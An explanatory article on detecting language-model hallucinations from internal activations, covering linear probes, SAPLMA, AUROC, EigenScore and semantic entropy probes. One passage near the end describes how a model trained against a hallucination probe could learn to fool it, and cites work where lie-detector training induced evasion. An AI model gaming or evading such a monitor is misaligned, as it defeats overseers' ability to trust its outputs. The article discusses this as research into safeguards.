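# Detecting hallucinations from a language model's internal activations

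## What hidden states are and how a hallucination detector is scored

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that is false or that goes beyond the document they were supposed to work from. Some detectors estimate how likely a piece of text is to be wrong from the numbers a model computes while processing it, without looking anything up. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced an early one called SAPLMA, a classifier trained on statements labelled true or false. Some later detectors estimate semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings of several sampled answers to the same question vary.

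### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one. Ordinary generation never changes a token already chosen.

Inside each round the model first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. Then the layers go to work on it, one after another. Each layer adds two things to the vector: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at that position alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it as a running sum:

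h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector h at one token after one layer; many papers call it an activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that after the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function rescales these scores into next-token probabilities. Everything the model has computed about the text so far therefore has to pass through hidden states.

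The smallest model in the original Llama series of 2023 has 6.7 billion parameters (usually rounded to 7), 32 layers, and hidden-state vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The 65-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). The small model therefore produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token, or about 13 million for a hundred-token answer. Most detectors use only one of these vectors.

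### Probes

People can't tell whether a sentence is true by reading the 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, but a small classifier called a probe can learn to predict this from labelled examples. The language model itself stays unchanged. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the name "linear classifier probe" and used probes to examine what the layers of a network contribute. A hallucination probe predicts truth or uncertainty instead of grammatical properties.

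The simplest version is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z = w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability of hallucination. For a toy hidden state of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.1, z is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.0 and p is 0.73.

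To train the probe, researchers run the language model over many examples, store the hidden states, and adjust only w and b until p is close to 1 on the hallucinated examples and close to 0 on the correct ones. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, count d + 1 trained numbers for a hidden state of length d. For the small Llama model, that is 4,097 trained numbers, while the model's own nearly seven billion stay fixed. Some detectors, including SAPLMA, replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

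Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that a probe's high accuracy only establishes that the information can be decoded from the hidden state. The model may never use that information, and the probe may have found something merely correlated with the property of interest. The first possibility hardly matters for a hallucination detector, which only needs to flag the right outputs. The second matters a great deal, because a feature that accompanies errors in the training examples may be unrelated to errors elsewhere.

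### Which layer, which token, which label

Building a detector of this kind requires choosing a layer. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that layers near the input handle low-level features of the text and that the last layer mostly handles predicting the next token, so they tried five positions from the middle of the network to the end. Later results broadly fit that reasoning. Mrykhin and Malykh tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, with 28, 36 and 64 layers. When they probed after the answer, the median best layers were the 19th, 25th and 57th, respectively. The best layer also varied by dataset, and in practice researchers choose it by testing different layers on a validation set.

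Researchers also have to choose which token's hidden state to read. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the entire input (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). The two natural choices are therefore the last token of the question, before the model has produced anything, and the last token of the answer. Kossen, Han and colleagues tried both in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024). Reading at the end of the question takes a single pass through the model and would let a system decline a question before generating an answer. But the hidden state there is the same whichever answer follows, so the detector can only rate the question and cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Some researchers instead average the hidden states over all the tokens of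 the answer.

Detectors also differ in their training signal. An accuracy probe learns from labels that mark each statement or answer as correct or incorrect, so someone has to supply the correct answers. A semantic entropy probe learns from labels that mark whether the model's sampled answers to a question vary widely in meaning, and computing these labels requires only the model's own output. Kossen and colleagues consider semantic entropy a better target because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the hidden states of several answers directly, without labels.

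### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. At least four different things are called hallucination or confused with it.

The clearest case of hallucination is a false statement, such as "Ice sinks in water". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls this factuality hallucination. A false statement counts regardless of what caused the error or how often the model repeats it.

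A claim can also lack support in a source the user supplied, which the literature calls a faithfulness hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarised reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. That summary is also false, but Azaria and Mitchell observe that research on summarisation counts a detail missing from the article as hallucinated even when the detail is true.

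Other errors are arbitrary. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on the next, given identical instructions. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call these unstable wrong answers confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and distinguish them from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for almost the reverse, an error that persists however one rephrases the question.

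Lying is different from hallucinating. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, and the benchmark uses consistency across responses as a stand-in for belief. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts a wrong answer as a hallucination if the prompt is a plain question, and as a lie if the prompt includes an instruction or incentive to mislead. *HACK* (2025) cites an earlier version of this distinction, between dishonesty and mere non-truthfulness. The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper refers to lying, but their data labels statements as true or false regardless of intent.

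These differences determine which errors a detector can catch. Resampling exposes arbitrary answers but not a misconception that the model repeats every time. An accuracy probe might catch both. Kim and colleagues found some support for this when they re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two mid-sized models. Among the methods based on uncertainty, those that used internal states were best at flagging persistent errors. Only a handful of methods fell into that group, so the result is suggestive at most.

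### Rival signals, and the case for looking inside

Besides hidden states, a hallucination detector can use four other sources of evidence. The first is token probabilities, which the model already computes when it writes an answer. A low average probability over the words of the answer suggests doubt. The second is agreement between samples, since a model that answers "Paris" three times is more likely to be right than one that answers "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin". The detector can also ask the model whether its answer is right, or how confident it is. Finally, it can use retrieval, which compares the answer with documents from a database or the web.

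Azaria and Mitchell argue that to predict text well, a model needs some internal marker of whether the previous sentence was true. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a statement that people used to believe this, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is likely to be followed by something about the other planets. A probe might find this marker in the hidden states.

A model with such a marker might still produce a false sentence, they argue, partly because it commits to one token at a time, and the evidence of an error may become available only after the words are generated. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong.

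The argument is weaker when the model has no relevant information. Azaria and Mitchell also imagine a model that has written "Tiztoutine has a population of", about a small Moroccan town, and must now guess a number. A hidden state could show that the number is a guess but could hardly show that it is wrong, so for errors like this a detector could at most pick up uncertainty.

Researchers also criticize the rival methods. The probability of a sentence depends on its length and on how common its words are, as well as on whether it is true. Chen and colleagues argue that turning hidden states into words loses information about meaning, so methods that compare finished answers have less information to use. Sampling also requires more computation. Kossen and colleagues note that it typically takes five to ten extra generations per question, while a probe needs one hidden state that the model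 has already computed.

Detectors that read hidden states need access to the model's internals. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort methods into black-box (text only), gray-box (text and probabilities) and white-box (hidden states or other internals). Users of a model behind a commercial interface often get only the text. Farquhar and colleagues had to drop their hidden-state comparison for GPT-4 because OpenAI exposed neither probabilities nor hidden states at the time. A partial workaround is to feed the finished answer to a second, open model and probe that one instead. Mrykhin and Malykh tried this on trivia questions, and the largest model they probed was typically the best detector, even for answers that another model had written.

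### AUROC by hand

Most papers on this topic report one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Suppose a detector scores three hallucinated answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one gives nine pairs. The table shows whether the hallucinated answer scored higher in each.

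| | Correct, 0.7 | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hallucinated, 0.6 | no | yes | yes |
| Hallucinated, 0.4 | no | yes | yes |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. (A tie would count as half.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it at 0.78, so a detector can rank answers well even when its probabilities, such as "90% likely to be wrong", are inaccurate. AUROC also doesn't depend on a threshold, though anyone who deploys the detector must set one. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches two of the three hallucinations and wrongly flags one of the three correct answers.

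AUROC also doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. That helps when comparing datasets, but it can mislead a user. If those same rates held over 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, the detector would flag about 67 of the hallucinated answers and 300 of the others. More than four out of five alarms would be false, even though the AUROC would still be 0.78.

Li and colleagues report overall AUROCs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that range from 0.57 to 0.75 for two white-box detectors. White-box methods averaged 0.66, the same as gray-box methods. Access to the internals makes better detection possible, but the result depends a good deal on how the detector uses them.

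### In and out of distribution

Researchers must test a probe on examples it did not train on, but those examples can be more or less similar to the training data. In an in-distribution test, researchers split one dataset, train the probe on one part and score it on the rest. The test questions are new, but their topics, format and typical errors resemble those in the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses topics, tasks or formats that were absent from the training data.

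The gap can be wide because a probe can rely on shortcuts specific to a dataset. If a model does badly on chemistry questions, for example, a probe can score well by recognising chemistry. Kossen and colleagues suggest that accuracy probes may do something similar. Such a probe would be of little use on a dataset without chemistry questions. Farquhar and colleagues add that reliable estimates of uncertainty matter most when the data shift, and deployed systems constantly receive questions that nobody anticipated.

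Studies vary in how much their test data differs from their training data. Azaria and Mitchell hold out one topic at a time, such as cities or animals, but every example is still a short factual statement. Mrykhin and Malykh hold out whole datasets, which is a much harder test. One dataset contains trivia questions, one school mathematics problems and one multiple-choice medical questions. When trained and tested on the same dataset, a linear probe on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached AUROCs of 0.76, 0.78 and 0.70 respectively. The held-out test used a different model, Gemma 3 12B, and the linear probe scored 0.55, 0.57 and 0.51. The two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable because the models differ, but the held-out scores are close to chance.

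## Probes trained on true and false labels: SAPLMA and its successors

### How SAPLMA works

Azaria and Mitchell built SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) to test whether hidden states contain a marker of truth that works the same way for any topic. If they do, a probe trained on sentences about animals and companies should also work on sentences about cities.

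Azaria and Mitchell expected a model to have an internal marker of truth because it would help the model predict the next sentence, as in their example of the sun and the Earth. That argument shows only that a model benefits from tracking how writers react to a sentence. If most writers share a misconception, the marker would track whether writers accept the sentence rather than whether it is true.

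To test the idea, Azaria and Mitchell needed clearly true and clearly false sentences on several unrelated topics. They found no such dataset, so they made one with 6,084 statements: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 about general scientific facts. They built the statements for the first five topics from tables. The row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a number from another randomly chosen row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". True and false statements made this way share the same templates and much the same vocabulary, so a classifier can learn little from the wording alone. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then removed 48 that at least one of two human checkers had questioned.

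The researchers then run each statement through the language model by itself and store the hidden state at the final token. The classifier passes the 4,096 numbers in that state through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. A final sigmoid gives the probability that the statement is true, whereas the earlier formula gave the probability of a hallucination. The classifier has about 1.09 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same hidden state. For each of the six topics, Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on the other five and tested it on that one.

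A network that size could memorise five thousand sentences. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the true and false labels and trained it again. It fitted 62.5% of the shuffled labels, against 86.4% of the real ones, so memorisation explains only part of the fit.

### What it found in 2023

SAPLMA's best average accuracy on OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, was 71%, using layer 20 of 32. Using the last layer gave 64%. On Llama-2-7b, the best average was 83%, using layer 16. Guessing would give about 50%. The same classifier reached only 54% when it used sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it about a new statement also gave 54%. The 71% and 83% averages are slightly inflated because each comes from whichever of five layers scored best on the test topics.

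Accuracy also varied a lot by topic. On Llama-2-7b it was 92% for cities but 69% for chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell guess that the models' training text contained more about cities, though they didn't test this.

The researchers also tested SAPLMA on sentences that OPT had written itself. They gave OPT a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and kept the 245 sentences that made a factual claim. Three people checked these on the web and judged 48.6% of them true. Trained on all six topics, SAPLMA classified 64% correctly at its best layer, now the 28th. Its AUROC there was 0.76, so it ranked true sentences above false ones better than the accuracy suggests. Much of the error came from the threshold, which led SAPLMA to label about 70% of the sentences true. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to pick a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. GPT-4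 got 84% when asked directly.

Some of these sentences were hard to label. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter. Training on artificial errors may also cause a more general problem. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to find passages that a source text did not support. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into text did poorly on errors that models had made themselves.

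Azaria and Mitchell's examples show why they preferred a probe to sentence probability. OPT gives "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the first is short and people write it often. SAPLMA scores them 0.03 and 0.62. Misspelling a name as "Kevin Duarnt" makes the true statement that he is a basketball player far less probable than the false statement that Kevin Durant is a baseball player, but SAPLMA scores them 0.71 and 0.0001. SAPLMA fails on "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which the researchers count as true, scoring it 0.05. These examples were hand-picked, and SAPLMA later proved weak on negated statements.

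### Finding the token that holds the answer

SAPLMA's statements end where the claim ends, so the final token is an obvious place to apply the probe. Chat models tend to keep writing after the claim. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model may answer Hartford and then describe the city. The hidden state at the last token then reflects the description instead of the answer.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) therefore probed the exact answer tokens, defined as those whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct ("Hartford" in the Connecticut example). They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely on ten datasets, and counted any error as a hallucination. The table gives AUROCs for one model, Mistral-7b-instruct, on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias),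 and mathematics.

| Signal | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest output score within the exact answer, no probe | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The signal is already strong just after the question, which Orgad and colleagues take to reflect the model's general ability to answer it. It then weakens, peaks at the exact answer, and drops again before partly recovering towards the end. Probing at the exact answer instead of the last token doesn't always help much. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.83. The method also needs an extra step to locate the answer, for which the researchers used a language model, and many long replies contain no single answer to locate.

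They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. The probes rarely beat the output scores in the last row of the table, which need no training. Most of the probes' AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence for a general marker of truth than it looks, because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. They reasoned that such a probe had found a real signal pointing the wrong way, but someone using it on new material would not know to reverse its predictions.

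Probes did transfer between tasks that require similar skills. Those trained on one set of factual questions worked on others (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set about film roles), and probes also transferred among common-sense reasoning tasks. Transfer between trivia and mathematics worked better in one direction than the other, which the researchers could not explain. They conclude that models have several separate representations of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. That fits SAPLMA's results, since nearly all of its six topics test recall of facts.

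Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of errors. The probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Hidden states therefore seem to be much better indicators of inconsistent answers than of repeated errors.

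### Long answers

A reply of several paragraphs can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Azaria and Mitchell anticipated this problem and suggested subtracting the hidden state after the previous statement from the hidden state after the current one. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead scores every token as the model writes it.

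They restrict themselves to entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text. They wrote prompts on subjects such as scientific topics, famous people and court cases, and asked models to answer in as much specific detail as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities.

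The probe gives each token a probability of being hallucinated, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. An entity may be only partly wrong. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are false, so the probe shouldn't learn to treat "born" as an error. Early in training, every token in a hallucinated entity counts as a positive example. Later, training puts more weight on the entity's highest-scoring token, so a false entity needs only one high score, while a true entity needs low scores on all its tokens.

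Obeso and colleagues tested a linear probe and a "LoRA probe", which also trains small additions to the language model's weights. The LoRA probe is a probe only in a loose sense because it changes the model, though a penalty during training can keep the model's output close to the original. They compared both with a version of semantic entropy. The table shows AUROCs for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

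| Test set | Linear, 8B | LoRA, 8B | Semantic entropy, 8B | Linear, 70B | LoRA, 70B | Semantic entropy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

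The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers. On short ones, the 8B model's plain next-token uncertainty scored 0.94, ahead of the linear probe. Training on short answers doesn't replace the expensive long-form labels, since probes trained that way scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers and tested on short ones trailed by under 0.05.

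The training data included neither HealthBench nor MATH, so the mathematics result is surprising given Orgad and colleagues' findings. It also contrasts with the near-chance scores that Mrykhin and Malykh got on held-out datasets. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 long and short answers from five models, and that variety may have helped, but nobody has isolated the cause. On the 8B model, semantic entropy did just as well on mathematics without any training labels.

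Mrykhin and Malykh's method, Prompt Embedding Probes, adds a few vectors to the model's input, usually at the beginning, and trains them together with a linear probe while the model's weights stay fixed. The method beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, raising the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.76 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter model. It did little to improve transfer to new datasets, except that the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.63 when TriviaQA was held out.

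Transfer between models is easier. When Obeso and colleagues used a LoRA probe built on one model to check text from another, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, designed a detector that relies on this transfer. A separate "observer" model processes a source document, a question and a finished answer, and a linear probe uses the average of the observer's hidden states over the answer to detect hallucinations, defined as content the source does not support. A single probe covered answers from six models, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 depending on the observer, and excluding a model's answers from training lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02. Asking the same observers directly whether anything was unsupported gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73.

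Probes also differ in how much text each score covers. Han and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes*, score whole claims, and tested this on models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their method needs only one answer, so it avoids the extra computation of sampling several. But a score for a whole claim can't show where in it the error starts. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find that starting point in three small models. None of their detectors found more than 40% of the starting tokens when using a model's own hidden states. A different model acting as an observer could do as well or better, even when it was the smaller of the two.

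Entity-level detection misses false statements that wrongly connect real entities, which are common. A statement that credits a scientist with someone else's discovery, for example, contains no invented entity to flag. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that errors in the web-search labels limit both how well a probe can learn and how far its score can be trusted. When allowed to wrongly flag 10% of correct entities, even their best probes catch only about 70% of hallucinated ones in long answers, which the researchers consider too unreliable for deployment.

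### Acting on a flag

The simplest response to a likely hallucination is to abstain. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Without the monitor, the 70B Llama model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold raised accuracy on attempted questions, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

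A system can also make more than one attempt. Azaria and Mitchell proposed deleting a flagged statement and generating another, while making the deleted words less likely so that the model doesn't repeat itself. Orgad and colleagues generated 30 answers and kept the one their probe rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose on all three datasets they tried, in some categories by 30 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains came on questions where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. Orgad and colleagues present this method as a diagnostic rather than a remedy, and generating 30 answers loses the speed that makes probes attractive.

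Probe scores can also be used to train the language model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, with Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in a long answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, then writes any retraction or correction. Two more probes grade the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. Their scores, combined with ratings for legibility and relevance, serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. The researchers estimate that using Gemini as the judge for the first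 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The full system cut hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from the model writing fewer errors in the first place, 13 from successful corrections and retractions, and 35 from inserting these into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the text more accurate. Goodfire's web page on the project, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the original model got about 25 points from such insertions without reinforcement learning. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it had not just become vaguer. Gemini also graded the final results, so its consistent mistakes could inflate the improvement, though the researchers audited some of its labels by hand.

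A model trained this way could learn to satisfy the probe instead of becoming more accurate. It could change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects errors, or write text that the probe wrongly rates as good. Prasad and colleagues guard against the first problem by computing the reward from a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text. Changing the trained model's hidden states alone therefore can't raise the reward, but misleading text still could. They found no sign of evasion, and the grading probes worked equally well on the trained model's own hidden states afterwards, but they accept that more training might change this.

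Other experiments give reason for caution about using detectors in training. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a linear probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added that probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which concerns lying rather than hallucination, models lied much more often when trained with a detector that missed more lies.

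## Detectors built on agreement between sampled answers: INSIDE and semantic entropy probes

Accuracy probes such as SAPLMA need labelled examples. Other detectors work without them by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers agree. Studies of these methods mostly count any answer that doesn't match a reference answer as a hallucination, whatever caused the error.

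Agreement in meaning is hard to measure because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". INSIDE compares the hidden states of the answers, while semantic entropy uses a language model to identify which answers mean the same thing.

### How EigenScore works

Chen and colleagues sample K = 10 answers to each question. For each answer, they take the last token's hidden state at the middle layer as a summary of the whole answer. They centre each vector by subtracting the mean of its own entries, then take the dot product of every pair of vectors to fill a 10-by-10 covariance matrix. An entry is large when the two answers' vectors point in similar directions.

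Next they add a small number, α = 0.001, to each entry on the matrix's diagonal and compute the eigenvalues λ, which measure how far the answers spread along K perpendicular directions. EigenScore is the average of their logarithms:

EigenScore = (ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ_K) / K

A higher score means the answers disagree more, so a hallucination is more likely. Without α, identical answers would give eigenvalues of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

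As an example, suppose there are three answers whose centred vectors all have length 1, and that answers with unrelated meanings have perpendicular vectors.

| Answers | Eigenvalues before adding α | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| All three identical | 3, 0, 0 | −4.24 |
| Two identical, one orthogonal | 2, 1, 0 | −2.07 |
| All three orthogonal | 1, 1, 1 | about 0 |

The first score is (ln 3.001 + 2 × ln 0.001)/3, or (1.10 − 13.82)/3. Each unused direction lowers the sum by about 6.9, so the score depends heavily on how many distinct directions the answers occupy.

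One of Chen and colleagues' real examples shows EigenScore's advantage over measuring word overlap. When LLaMA-7B was asked whom the United States won its independence from, its answers were a mix of "britain", "england" and "great britain". A word-overlap measure wrongly flagged them as a hallucination, but EigenScore did not. When the model was asked where the body best absorbs iron, its answers ranged from the small intestine to the liver and fatty tissue, and EigenScore flagged them.

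Chen and colleagues justify the score by its link to differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points with covariance matrix Σ in d dimensions, it equals

½ ln det Σ + (d/2)(ln 2π + 1)

The determinant, det Σ, is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Apart from scaling and a constant, this is the same quantity as EigenScore. The match is loose because hidden states may not follow a Gaussian distribution, and because this method centres each vector on its own mean, whereas a true covariance matrix measures distances from the average answer. Ten identical answers would give a true covariance matrix of zeros, but this method's matrix would still have one large eigenvalue.

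### What INSIDE found, and what it costs

The table compares EigenScore's AUROC on LLaMA-7B with the best of four rival methods. Lexical similarity measures word overlap between the sampled answers, and perplexity uses the average log-probability of the tokens in one answer.

| Dataset | EigenScore | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.804 | 0.748 (lexical similarity) |
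| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.815 | 0.749 (lexical similarity) |
| Natural Questions | 0.765 | 0.740 (perplexity) |
| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.836 (perplexity) |

EigenScore's lead is largest on the two datasets that include a passage, where answers tend to be longer. Most TriviaQA answers are one or two words, and Chen and colleagues suggest that averaging token probabilities works well enough for answers that short.

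For these figures, the researchers used a separate model to determine whether each answer was similar enough to the reference. They got similar results with labels based on word overlap, though *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) disputes the use of such labels. Li and colleagues later measured only 0.59 to 0.64 for EigenScore on question answering with newer models, though they used five samples and averaged the hidden states over the answer.

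The extra running time comes mainly from generating ten answers instead of one. Computing the score takes only 0.06 seconds per question, including a clipping step described below. The software can generate the ten answers together, so they need not take ten times as long as one. Using fewer answers saves time but reduces accuracy. On Natural Questions, performance rose until about 15 answers and then levelled off.

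### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues also start by sampling ten answers, but they group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They check this with a language model that is given the question along with the answers, since "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.

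The last step computes the entropy of the clusters. In the simplest version, called discrete semantic entropy, the share of answers in cluster k is pₖ = nₖ/N, where nₖ is the number of answers in it and N is the number sampled. Then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose seven of ten answers are Paris, two are Lyon and one is Nice. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. The formula in Kossen and colleagues' paper divides by the number of clusters instead of the number of answers, N. This must be a slip, since the shares in this example would then add up to more than 3.

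Another version weights each cluster by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. The discrete version performs about as well and needs only the text, so it also works on models whose internals are hidden.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states to predict correctness. Farquhar and colleagues trained the classifier on only 400 examples per dataset, which may have lowered its score.

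Clustering can separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate clusters and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any.

Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of one person can differ just by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of these answers and the original claim together. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true, but it multiplies the number of generations again.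 *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

### Predicting the entropy from one hidden state

Semantic entropy probes need sampled answers only during training. Kossen and colleagues have the model write its most likely answer to each training question and store a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers to the question and compute the semantic entropy of those ten. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, choosing the cut-off that keeps the values within each group as close together as possible. With entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, for example, the cut-off would fall between 0.3 and 1.6. Finally, they train a linear probe to predict a question's group from the hidden state alone.

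Training the probe doesn't require anyone to mark answers as correct, so any suitable collection of questions can serve as training data. The probe predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Its scores were only slightly lower when it read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

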